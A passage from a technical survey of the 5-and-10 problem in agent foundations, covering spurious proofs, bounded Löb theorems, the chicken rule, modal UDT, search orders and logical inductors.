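The payoffs are the same as before, but a genuine proof that taking the 10 pays 10 must now show that the computation ends, which may make the proof very long. The spurious proof is about as long as before. It shows that taking the 10 "pays" nothing by showing that A() takes the 5, and this needs only the first line of U(), not the computation. Because the agent prefers short proofs, it now finds the spurious one first. A reply under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the more general point that spurious proofs are more likely to come first as the universe gets more complicated.

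Slepnev adds that if the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the 5 because of the same spurious proof, and that would be the correct choice. Testing the agent in that world would not reveal its faulty reasoning.

The agent from 2010 is better protected because it compares all the proofs within its limit instead of stopping at the first. Suppose it found both an honest proof that taking the 10 pays 10 and a spurious proof that taking the 10 pays nothing. Together they imply that the agent does not take the 10, and a few more lines yield "if A() = 10 then U() = 1,000,000". The agent would then take the 10, which contradicts what it has just proved in PA. So if PA is consistent and the limit leaves room for those extra lines, an agent that finds the honest proof will not also find the spurious one. A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gives essentially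 this argument. Another comment notes that the agent cannot use this argument to work out what it will do, because it cannot prove that PA is consistent.

The argument applies only when the honest proof fits within the limit. If U() contains a long enough computation, the honest proof does not fit, and the argument no longer rules out the spurious one. The chicken rule and certain fixed search orders are meant to make the protection against spurious proofs more reliable.

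### A proof from a separate supplier

In Slepnev's construction of 2012, the agent does not search for proofs at first. It receives one from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. With the acts renamed to match the 5 and the 10, the programs are:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 5: return 5
    return 10

A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        "A(Q()) = a implies U() = u, and
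         A(Q()) ≠ a implies U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise, decide by some other method
```

The condition in A() requires a proof that act a yields u and that no other act yields more, which seems reasonable. The program Q() supplies the proof. Slepnev first tried to give A() the proof directly, but the proof would have had to contain statements about what A() does on receiving that same proof, and no proof is long enough to contain itself. A short program that generates the proof avoids this problem because the proof can mention the program instead.

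Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 5 implies U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 5 implies U() ≤ 5". Q() searches all possible proofs in order and returns the first proof of X. The definitions of X and Q() refer to each other, which quining makes possible. If X is provable, Q() returns a proof of it, A() verifies the proof and returns 5, and U() returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its condition is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q() therefore finds a proof of X, and A() takes the 5.

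Q() sets no limit on its search, and would run forever if X had no proof. A() never reaches the method it would otherwise use, so the quality of that method makes no difference. The same construction works for an act with any payoff, since one can write a corresponding sentence for that payoff. Slepnev concludes that a source of proofs can be unsafe even if its arguments are guaranteed to be valid, because valid arguments can lead such an agent to any act. The supplier here is malicious, but an ordinary preference for short proofs can do similar damage by accident, as in the world with the long computation.

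*pitfalls with proofs*, a later LessWrong post, discusses an agent with a similar weakness. In that post, the statement to be proved is that the agent takes a certain action when someone shows it that specific proof.

### Whether a limit on the search prevents the problem

Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length, but A() searches only up to a limit. The derivation shows that P has a proof, but that proof might be too long for A() to find. If the limit is small enough, A() finds no proof and returns 10. It isn't obvious that a high enough limit would let A() find one, since raising the limit changes A() and so changes the sentence it has to prove.

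Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem that rules this out. Critch measures length in characters, because a proof of three lines could have lines too long for any computer to store. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. The theorem is:

$$\text{If } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big), \text{ then for some } \hat{k},\ \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k).$$

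The symbol ⊢ means provability in PA or a similar system that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations. The function f sets the search limit and must not grow too slowly. Critch uses a function E such that the system can verify, within E(n) characters, that a given proof of n characters exists. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of E(c log k). Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n for practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) = k is far more than enough.

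To apply this to the 5 and the 10, let Aₖ() be the agent that searches all proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be the sentence P with Aₖ() in place of A(). If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then Aₖ() finds it and returns 5, which makes p(k) true. The argument is the same for every k, so PA can prove this implication for all k at once. By Critch's theorem, PA then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

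The proof must also fit within the agent's limit. PA has a single proof, of some fixed length N, that covers every k above the threshold. Adding a few lines that put a particular k into the general statement gives a proof for that k, with a length of at most about 2N plus the number of binary digits in k. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that is only 333 digits. The proof length grows very slowly while the limit grows in step with k, so for large enough k the agent finds the proof and returns 5.

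Critch's proof of the theorem follows Löb's but also tracks proof lengths. It replaces S with a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than log k but slowly enough for the system to verify proofs of that length within the limit f(k). Joining two proofs adds only a constant to their combined length, so each step of Löb's argument stays within the limit once k is large. This gives one general proof of ψ(k). Its instance for a particular k is shorter than g(k) characters, so the condition in ψ(k) is met and p(k) follows.

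The theorem does not give the size of the threshold, so it does not settle what Aₖ() does for a given modest k. But it does show that a limit is not enough by itself to prevent the agent from taking the 5. Raising the limit can even make an agent that takes the 10 switch to the 5.

Intuitions about these cases are unreliable. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot does against a copy of itself when both have a large but finite search limit. None of them gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected each program to wait for the other until its search ran out and then defect, but for large limits both find a proof and cooperate.

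### A machine-checked version

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved results of this kind in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's source code. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. It adds no axioms to Lean's standard three.

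Critch assumed that the programs' proof system meets certain efficiency conditions. Duclaux and colleagues instead fix a particular system, PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and prove the properties they need. Critch expected the effort of verifying a proof to be proportional to its length. They prove only a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, but this is enough because Löb's argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k. It follows that the bounded theorem holds and that two copies of a program with FairBot's rule cooperate for every large enough limit.

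Duclaux and colleagues prove a result close to the five-and-ten problem. A program called DIMCID plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by searching for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and it defects if it finds one. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell gave an example in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong, and that for large enough limits DIMCID defects against every program. Their argument is the same for every opponent. If one can prove that DIMCID defects, one can also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because its first half is false. DIMCID would find this second proof and defect. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded theorem such a proof exists.

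The proof that DIMCID finds against CooperateBot is spurious in the same way as the proof about the 10. CooperateBot would not defect if DIMCID cooperated, and the sentence it proves is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. The error happens to help DIMCID here, since defecting against a program that always cooperates gives the highest payoff in the game. It hurts DIMCID against a program with FairBot's rule. That program finds no proof that DIMCID will cooperate, so both defect, and with the paper's payoffs each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

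The formalisation also shows why an action is harder to predict when it follows from a failed search than when it follows from a proof. Suppose a program searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the system would have proved a falsehood. So it defects, but no proof of up to k symbols shows that it does. In general, a proof that a search has failed may have to be longer than the search limit, and how much longer is an open problem about the lengths of consistency proofs. This makes it hard to predict that Aₖ() will take the 10, which it does only when its search fails. Predicting that it will take the 5 doesn't require proving that a search fails, because Aₖ() takes the 5 when it finds the proof.

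## Taking any action one can prove one will not take

The spurious proof about the 10 depends on PA proving that A() does not take the 10. The chicken rule blocks this by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. If PA proved that A() does not take the 10, A() would take it, making the proved statement false, so a proof system that proves only truths cannot contain such a proof. Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov, who worked out the rule in April 2011, stated it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

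### The agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev and Nesov's agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* can consult a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program would ever stop. No computer can do this for all programs, but assuming the device removes the arbitrary limit on the length of proofs. To find out whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a sentence, the agent asks whether a program that looks through all of S's proofs for that sentence would stop. It then chooses in three steps:

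1. If S proves "A() ≠ a" for some act a, return a.
2. For each act a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some act has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff found in step 2.

In Newcomb's problem, written as a program, this agent takes one box (act 1) and gets the million. The proof has two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000". Both follow from the text of U() alone.

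**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it proves no other payoff for either act. Suppose S proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 42". U() cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove "A() ≠ 1". Step 1 would then make A() return 1, or return 2 if S also proved "A() ≠ 2" and the agent checked that first. Either way, A() returns an act that S proved it does not return, so S is not sound. The same argument works for act 2.

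Step 1 therefore never applies, step 2 finds 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 returns 1. In the five-and-ten problem, the rule blocks the second step of the derivation that uses Löb's theorem. If PA proved the spurious sentence P, it would also prove that A() does not take the 10, and A() would then take the 10. That would make P false, so PA can no longer prove "if P is provable, then P".

Only Lemma 2 uses soundness. Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, which is a stronger claim than unsoundness, and corrected it after a reader's comment. To be inconsistent, S would have to prove "A() = 1" as well as "A() ≠ 1". It can do this if step 1 checks act 1 first, because S can verify its own proof of "A() ≠ 1" and then prove that step 1 returns 1. But if step 1 checks act 2 first, S would also have to prove that the agent gets past that check, and so that S does not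 prove "A() ≠ 2". An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to S proving its own consistency.

The contradiction does appear in the larger system that adds "S is consistent" to S as an axiom, so with two acts it is enough to assume that this larger system is consistent. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) uses this weaker assumption, with PA as S, for an agent that is a formula instead of a program. After applying the chicken rule, that agent cooperates if PA proves that cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting, and otherwise defects. In worlds where its act alone determines its payoff, it cooperates exactly when cooperating gives the higher payoff, even though it treats the two acts as unequally as the agents that chose wrongly without the rule. Two copies of it also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

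S cannot prove Lemma 2, because the lemma implies that S is consistent. S also cannot prove that the agent takes one box. If it did, it would also prove "A() ≠ 2", and the agent would take both boxes. However, the person analysing the agent can use a stronger system than the agent does. If the agent uses PA, ordinary set theory can prove that PA is sound and that A() returns 1, and the agent does not react to proofs in set theory. This answers a reader's objection that any system able to carry out the whole proof must be unsound.

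The agent is optimal relative to S, meaning that if S proves which act is best, the agent takes that act. If S proves no payoff for some act, the agent gives up at step 2. A reader suggested counting such acts as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call the resulting agent optimal, because unprovable payoffs often arise in games between players with different programs or payoffs, and Slepnev had no good solution for those games.

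### Which search orders are safe

In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) asks whether a well-chosen search order could replace the chicken rule. The agent also has a halting oracle and uses PA. For each act aᵢ, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first u for which PA proves "if I take aᵢ, the payoff is u". It then takes the act with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered act.

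The model assumes that the payoff depends only on which act the agent takes, so any other agent that took the same act would get the same payoff. It also assumes that PA can prove the true payoff, uᵢ, of each act aᵢ. Let fᵢ be the payoff that the agent searches for first on aᵢ.

Under these assumptions, the agent always stores either uᵢ or fᵢ. PA proves the sentence with uᵢ, so the search ends there at the latest. If the search ends earlier, PA has proved two different payoffs for aᵢ and therefore proves that the agent does not take aᵢ. PA can then prove any payoff for aᵢ, including the first one on the list, so the agent stores fᵢ. The order of the payoffs after the first makes no difference.

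Three definitions then determine what the agent does. In each, "greater" includes a tie that the tie-breaking rule would settle in favour of aₖ.

- aₖ is **above** aᵢ if uₖ is greater than uᵢ. Otherwise it is below aᵢ.
- aₖ **dominates** aᵢ if both uₖ and fₖ are greater than fᵢ.
- aₖ is **safe** if it dominates every act above it and no act below it dominates it.

Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe act and that the agent takes it. The proof relies mainly on Löb's theorem. Suppose aₖ dominates aᵢ. If PA proves that the agent does not take aᵢ, the agent stores fᵢ for it. Whatever the agent stores for aₖ is greater, so the agent does not take aᵢ. PA can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves outright that the agent does not take aᵢ. The agent therefore never takes a dominated act, however good that act is.

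The act the agent takes must also dominate any better act that it passes up. Suppose the agent takes aₖ although aᵢ is better. Since PA is sound, the agent has stored the true payoff uₖ for aₖ. It must have stored a lower value for aᵢ, which can only be fᵢ. If aₖ did not dominate aᵢ, then fₖ would be lower than fᵢ, so a proof that the agent does not take aₖ would make it store fₖ and reject aₖ in favour of aᵢ. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that the agent does not take aₖ. But the agent does take aₖ, so this would contradict PA's soundness.

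In the five-and-ten problem, taking the 10 has a higher true payoff than taking the 5. The agent takes the 5 exactly when the 5 dominates the 10. The table shows the result for several search orders when ties go to the 10.

| First payoff searched for on the 5 | First payoff searched for on the 10 | Does the 5 dominate the 10? | Act taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes, because 5 > 0 for both comparisons | 5 |
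| 10 | 0 | Yes, because 5 > 0 and 10 > 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | No, because 0 is not greater than 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | No, because 5 is not greater than 10 | 10 |

The first row shows the familiar failure. In the last row, the agent starts by assigning the highest possible payoff to both acts. The third row also gives the right answer, but only because of the tie-breaking rule. The agent would take the 5 if ties went to the 5.

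A designer who already knew each act's payoff could pick any search order that works for those payoffs, but would not need the agent. Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that, for a designer who knows only the acts and the possible payoffs, the only search sure to find the best act starts with the highest possible payoff on every act. If there is no highest payoff, the agent starts with ∞, a symbol that ranks above every payoff. The proof considers the act aᵢ with the lowest fᵢ. If some possible payoff y is higher than fᵢ, another act may truly pay y. That act then dominates aᵢ, and the agent will not take aᵢ even if aᵢ pays far more than y.

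The last step assumes that aᵢ could yield more than y, so the argument holds without exception only when payoffs have no upper limit. For example, if the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, an agent with two acts that breaks ties in favour of the second can start with 10 on the first act and 5 on the second. By the theorem, it still always gets the best available payoff. Such exceptions are narrow and depend on the tie-breaking rule.

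Starting with ∞ is another form of the chicken rule. No action has a payoff of ∞, so PA can prove "if I take aᵢ, the payoff is ∞" only by proving that the agent does not take aᵢ. The agent would then store ∞ for aᵢ and take either aᵢ or another action with ∞ stored. Either way, PA would have proved, falsely, that the agent does not take the action it takes.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges a simpler method for worlds of this kind, where only the act matters. The agent could work out what U() would return if some other program took each act, and no spurious proof would arise. But the aim was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, as in Newcomb's problem, and such agents have to reason about their own output.

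### Modal updateless decision theory

Slepnev later found a version that needs no separate rule, called modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT). Slepnev presented it under the forum name cousin_it (2017) in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which first came out in 2014. Modal UDT uses provability logic, which treats sentences such as "A() = 10" as single letters and keeps only the ordinary connectives and a box that means "PA proves". A mechanical procedure can decide which formulas of this logic hold, so calculating what the agent does requires no oracle.

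One can write the agent as a search from the best payoff to the worst:

```
A():
    for each payoff u, from best to worst:
        for each act a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u": return a
    return a default act
```

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first checks whether PA proves that taking the 5 yields 10. The text of U() shows that taking the 5 yields 5, so PA could prove this only by proving that the agent does not take the 5. If PA did prove this, the agent would take the 5 and PA would be unsound, so there is no such proof. The agent next checks whether PA proves that taking the 10 yields 10. PA does, so the agent takes the 10 without checking whether PA proves that taking the 10 yields 0.

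Abram Demski commented under the post that this procedure contains a kind of chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it will not take an act, it can prove that the act has the best possible payoff, and so it takes the act. One can see the rule emerge from the formula for an agent with two acts and one payoff that it wants. Let a mean "the agent takes the first act" and o mean "the agent gets the payoff it wants". The agent takes the first act exactly when the following holds:

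$$\Box(a \to o)\;\lor\;\big(\Box(a \to \neg o)\,\land\,\neg\Box(\neg a \to o)\big).$$

Let the first act be taking the 5 and the wanted payoff be 10. The agent gets the 10 only if it does not take the 5, so o is equivalent to ¬a. The first part becomes □(a → ¬a), which is the same as □¬a. The second part is false, because PA certainly proves ¬a → ¬a. The formula for the agent therefore reduces to

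$$a \leftrightarrow \Box\neg a,$$

which means that the agent takes the 5 exactly when PA proves that it does not. PA proves no falsehoods, so the agent takes the 10.

Modal UDT does not rule out every spurious proof. Suppose that for each payoff it checks the 10 before the 5. It then stops at its first question, and PA can prove that it does. PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the 5 and, vacuously, that if it takes the 5 it gets 10. This is harmless because the agent already gets 10. Fallenstein pointed out in a comment that cousin_it's claim should be that either the agent gets the best possible outcome or it finds no spurious proofs.

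The guarantee still depends on whether PA can prove the payoff of each act. If the payoffs depend on a question that PA cannot settle, the agent may find no proof and take its default act, which could be the worse one. When the act alone determines the payoff, adding the true payoff of each act to PA as an axiom corrects this.

### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. This can have practical effects. For example, FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and it can never find such a proof about an agent with the explicit rule. The proof would also show that the agent does not defect, which would make the agent defect. So FairBot defects against every such agent that uses PA, even one that would have cooperated.

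The corollary is a partial reply, since it suggests that an agent that can see every consequence of its axioms must either limit its self-knowledge or risk choosing a worse action. But this limit is narrower than "sabotage" implies, because it applies only to proofs in the agent's own system. A stronger system can still predict the agent. Modal UDT limits self-knowledge less, since PA can sometimes prove what the agent will do.

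An agent that can edit its own source code might delete the rule, because step 1 never applies if S is sound and so may look like wasted code. Deleting it changes what S can prove about the agent, which may make spurious proofs available. The agent cannot show within S that step 1 never applies, because that would again require S to prove its own consistency. Benson-Tilsen leaves open what the agent would do. Modal UDT has no separate instruction to delete, but an agent that could rewrite its whole search might still replace it with an unsafe one.

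*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes how a spurious proof might avoid the rule. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. From scans of its brain, one could prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving which action it takes. One could also prove that if it takes the 10, it pictures a 10. Assuming that it takes the 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which one can prove any payoff. A perfect prediction of the agent's choice could replace the picture in this argument.

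This objection fails against an agent with a halting oracle. If S proves that the agent pictures a 5 and not a 10, and that taking the 10 would involve picturing a 10, then S also proves that the agent does not take the 10. Step 1 would find this proof, however roundabout, and the agent would take the 10. A sound S therefore cannot prove the fact about the picture. The objection has more force against an agent with a limited search, which might find the spurious payoff without finding the proof that triggers the rule. The post's more general complaint also stands: the rule prevents one kind of contradiction but does not define what would happen if the agent acted differently.

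### Nonstandard models and short proofs

The models of PA show what the agent uses in place of such a definition. A model is any structure that satisfies PA's axioms, and PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in all of its models. The ordinary numbers are one model. Nonstandard models also contain infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these models one such number counts as the code of a proof that 0 = 1. The sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true in those models, even though the number corresponds to no real proof.

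When PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u", the payoff is u in every model of PA in which the agent takes a. If the agent does not really take a, all these models are nonstandard. If the agent also follows the chicken rule and can prove a payoff for every act, then "PA proves that A() ≠ a" is true in these models, and the agent takes a because of the rule. Such an agent in effect evaluates an act it will not take by considering situations in which PA proves a false statement.

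This causes a problem when two agents differ only in whether step 1 checks cooperation or defection first. In a model where PA is inconsistent, each agent takes the action it checks first, so one cooperates and the other defects. PA therefore cannot prove that they act alike, and the argument that leads identical copies to cooperate does not apply to them.

The payoff can also depend on whether arithmetic has gone wrong. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives this example:

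```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if PA is inconsistent: return 0
    return 10

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10": return 1
    else: return 2
```

The agent is a simplified modal UDT. PA is consistent, so act 1 seems to be worth 10. But the agent takes act 2 and gets 5, because PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". The argument inside PA runs as follows:

1. Suppose that A() = 1. Then the search succeeded, so PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
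2. PA can check that the search succeeded, so PA also proves "A() = 1", and therefore "U() = 10".
3. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U() = 0.

This proof differs from the earlier spurious ones because PA does not prove "A() ≠ 1". In a model where PA is inconsistent, the search trivially succeeds, and the agent takes act 1 and gets 0. The chicken rule has no effect here, since it applies only when there is a proof that the agent will not take an act. The Troll Bridge problem uses similar reasoning against a wider range of agents.

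An agent confined to PA does not know that PA is consistent, but this is a poor defense of its reasoning. One would expect that ignorance to leave it with no definite view of what act 1 pays, yet PA proves that act 1 pays 0. If the agent uses a stronger system that includes the consistency of PA as an axiom, it can prove that act 1 pays 10, which solves this example. The problem returns in a world that tests the consistency of the stronger system.

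The post presents the example as a counterexample to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a program returned an output that it does not return. Genuine proofs about an act are often shorter than spurious ones. Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ", then ψ really is what would follow from φ. Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had suggested similar tests in 2011. Slepnev replied that someone could make such a test fail by tampering with the formal system so that some proofs are longer than others.

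In the example, φ is "A() = 1" and ψ is "U() = 0". PA proves "if φ then ψ" and has no proof of "if φ then not ψ", so the conjecture implies that taking act 1 would have given U() = 0. The example also works when both proofs exist, as they do if the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" then needs a length that grows only like log n. PA can also prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", because a proof can trace the agent's run and show that it does not take act 1. That proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken act 1.

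The counterexample post traces the fault to step 1 of the argument, where the inference in PA runs backwards from the act to the successful search that must have caused it. This inference is logically valid, but a causal decision theorist would cut the link between the act and its causes before working out the act's consequences. Nobody had an equivalent of this cut for logical facts.

*Proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited* tries to save the idea by giving each payoff a score between 0 and 1. Both the payoff and a contradiction are proved from the assumption that the agent takes a given act, and the payoff scores higher when its shortest proof is short relative to the contradiction's. If there is a short proof that two payoffs differ, they cannot both score much above 2/3. But an update to the post reports a counterexample to this version as well.

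### The rule for agents with probabilities

An EDT agent has its own reason to use a chicken rule. Demski noted in another comment under cousin_it's post that if such an agent can prove which act it will take, calculating probabilities conditional on the other acts may require dividing by zero. The obvious counterpart of the rule is to immediately take any act that has probability 0.

Benson-Tilsen warns that this may not be enough. In Paul Christiano and colleagues' 2013 framework, a reasoner can have beliefs about its own probabilities, but it knows them only to within an arbitrarily small margin. There the rule may ensure only that each act has an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The ratio no longer has a zero denominator, but the estimate for the act then depends on whatever the agent thinks could cause something so unlikely,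 as in the cosmic ray case. Epsilon-exploration, which takes each available act with a small fixed probability, instead keeps each act's probability above an ordinary positive minimum.

The problem recurs in this setting, which Benson-Tilsen takes as further evidence that a logically omniscient agent must restrict what it knows about itself. The alternative is an agent that is not logically omniscient and assigns probabilities to logical facts it has not yet worked out, including facts about its own output.

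## Logical inductors and predictions about one's own program

A logical inductor is a computable process that gives probabilities to logical sentences, including unproved ones such as "A() = 5". If its probabilities are treated as prices for bets, no efficiently computable betting strategy with limited risk can profit without bound. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) propose this standard in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* as a weaker form of the one in the traditional argument for the laws of probability. That argument says that anyone whose prices break those laws can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets on which they are sure to lose. The researchers object that avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can construct one by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

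### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues assign every sentence φ a share worth \$1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 0.75 means a probability of 75 per cent.

Meanwhile, a deductive process gradually outputs theorems. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

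The bettors are programs called traders. For each day n, a trader produces a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficient if it produces this strategy in time at most polynomial in n. The amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may buy less and less as a price rises towards 0.6, but it may not switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.6. A trader's strategy does not have to use the meaning of the sentences. One trader might only compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy shares in the cheaper sentence and sell shares in the more expensive one.

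On day n, a trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of true and false that fits the theorems revealed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day without risk.

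A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends \$5. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least \$10 under every remaining truth assignment.

**Logical induction criterion.** A market is a logical inductor relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

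### Prices that leave no profit

The trades depend on the day's prices, and the prices have to allow for the trades. With a single trader, one can start from any prices V and adjust them. The new price of φ is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + T_V(\varphi))\big),$$

where T_V(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader buys at prices V, counted as negative if it sells. So the price goes up if the trader wants to buy and down if it wants to sell, but never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost \$1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit whichever sentences are true.

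For example, a trader that buys 0.6 − x shares at price x trades nothing at 0.6, so 0.6 is the fixed point. A trader that bought one share at any price below 0.6 and sold one at 0.6 or above would have no fixed point, which is why the construction requires continuity.

The exact fixed point may not be rational, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all days, the trader gains less than \$1.

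The algorithm deals with every efficient trader at once by combining them into one. It numbers the efficient traders and makes a version of each with a budget of \$1, another with \$2, and so on, scaling down any trade that could overspend the budget. On day n the combined trader includes the first n traders, and the version of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together, the weighted versions can lose at most \$2. If one version could gain without bound, the combined trader could too, even though that version's weight is small. But the prices keep the combined trader's gain below \$1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

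This also avoids the regress that stops A() from running a copy of itself. A() can look up the price of "A() = 5" because the algorithm sets that price in a finite number of steps, without waiting for A() to return.

### Predicting a program before it finishes

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price kept falling below p − ε and rising above p + ε, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every sentence that PA proves and 0 for every sentence that it refutes. If two sentences provably exclude each other, the limiting price of their disjunction is the sum of their limiting prices.

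If A() halts, PA can prove what it returns by tracing its run. The limiting price of "A() = 5" is therefore 0 or 1, and the 0/0 problem comes back. An agent that wants to use its uncertainty about its own action must use the prices from a particular day.

The most useful results about particular days concern sequences of sentences, so consider a series of decisions. On day n a program Aₙ() chooses between the 5 and the 10, and Uₙ() pays out whatever it returns. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be theorems such that an efficient program can write down φₙ, even if the proof of φₙ is extremely long. Then

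$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

If the price were below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, collect at least ε in profit and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices to the beliefs of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who would begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

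If Aₙ() returns 10 every day and its source code is quick to write down, the price of "Aₙ() = 10" on day n tends to 1, however long Aₙ() takes to run. This is compatible with Lloyd's proof that no general method predicts every decider as fast as it decides. A logical inductor may be wrong on any finite number of days, and it need not be nearly certain about a program that varies its choice. Levine suggests using such prices to predict what another player's program will do. FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent cooperates or does not, whereas a price can represent partial confidence while the search for a proof continues.

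Prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences before anyone knows which are true. For example, the prices of "Aₙ() = 5" and "Aₙ() = 10" on day n add up to nearly 1 for large n. If Aₙ() equals 5 on a tenth of days, in a pattern that no efficient method can predict even with access to the prices, then the price of "Aₙ() = 5" tends to 0.1.

There is also a guarantee of calibration, which means that sentences with a price near 80 per cent should be true about 80 per cent of the time. Let Tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if PA refutes it. Let wᵢ be 1 when Pᵢ(φᵢ) is well inside the range from a to b, 0 when it is outside, and something in between near the edges. If the weights add up to infinity and the weighted frequency of truth

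$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i T_i}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}$$

converges, then its limit lies between a and b.

The frequency need not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a different unpredictable digit of π decides whether all the sentences in each block are true or all are false. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but after a billion true sentences in a row, the prices look badly calibrated. In such cases, calibration guarantees only that the frequency returns close to the right range infinitely often.

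### A sentence about its own price

PA can describe any computation, including the one that sets the prices, so some sentences are about prices. A logical inductor's prices for these are nearly right if they leave a small margin. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ and bounds a and b, there are margins δₙ and errors εₙ, both shrinking to zero, such that:

- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ.
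- If Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

Nothing follows when Pₙ(φₙ) is within δₙ of a or b. The margin matters for sentences that refer to their own price. For a number p strictly between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma supplies sentences χₙ such that

$$\mathrm{PA} \vdash \chi_n \leftrightarrow \big(P_n(\chi_n) < p\big).$$

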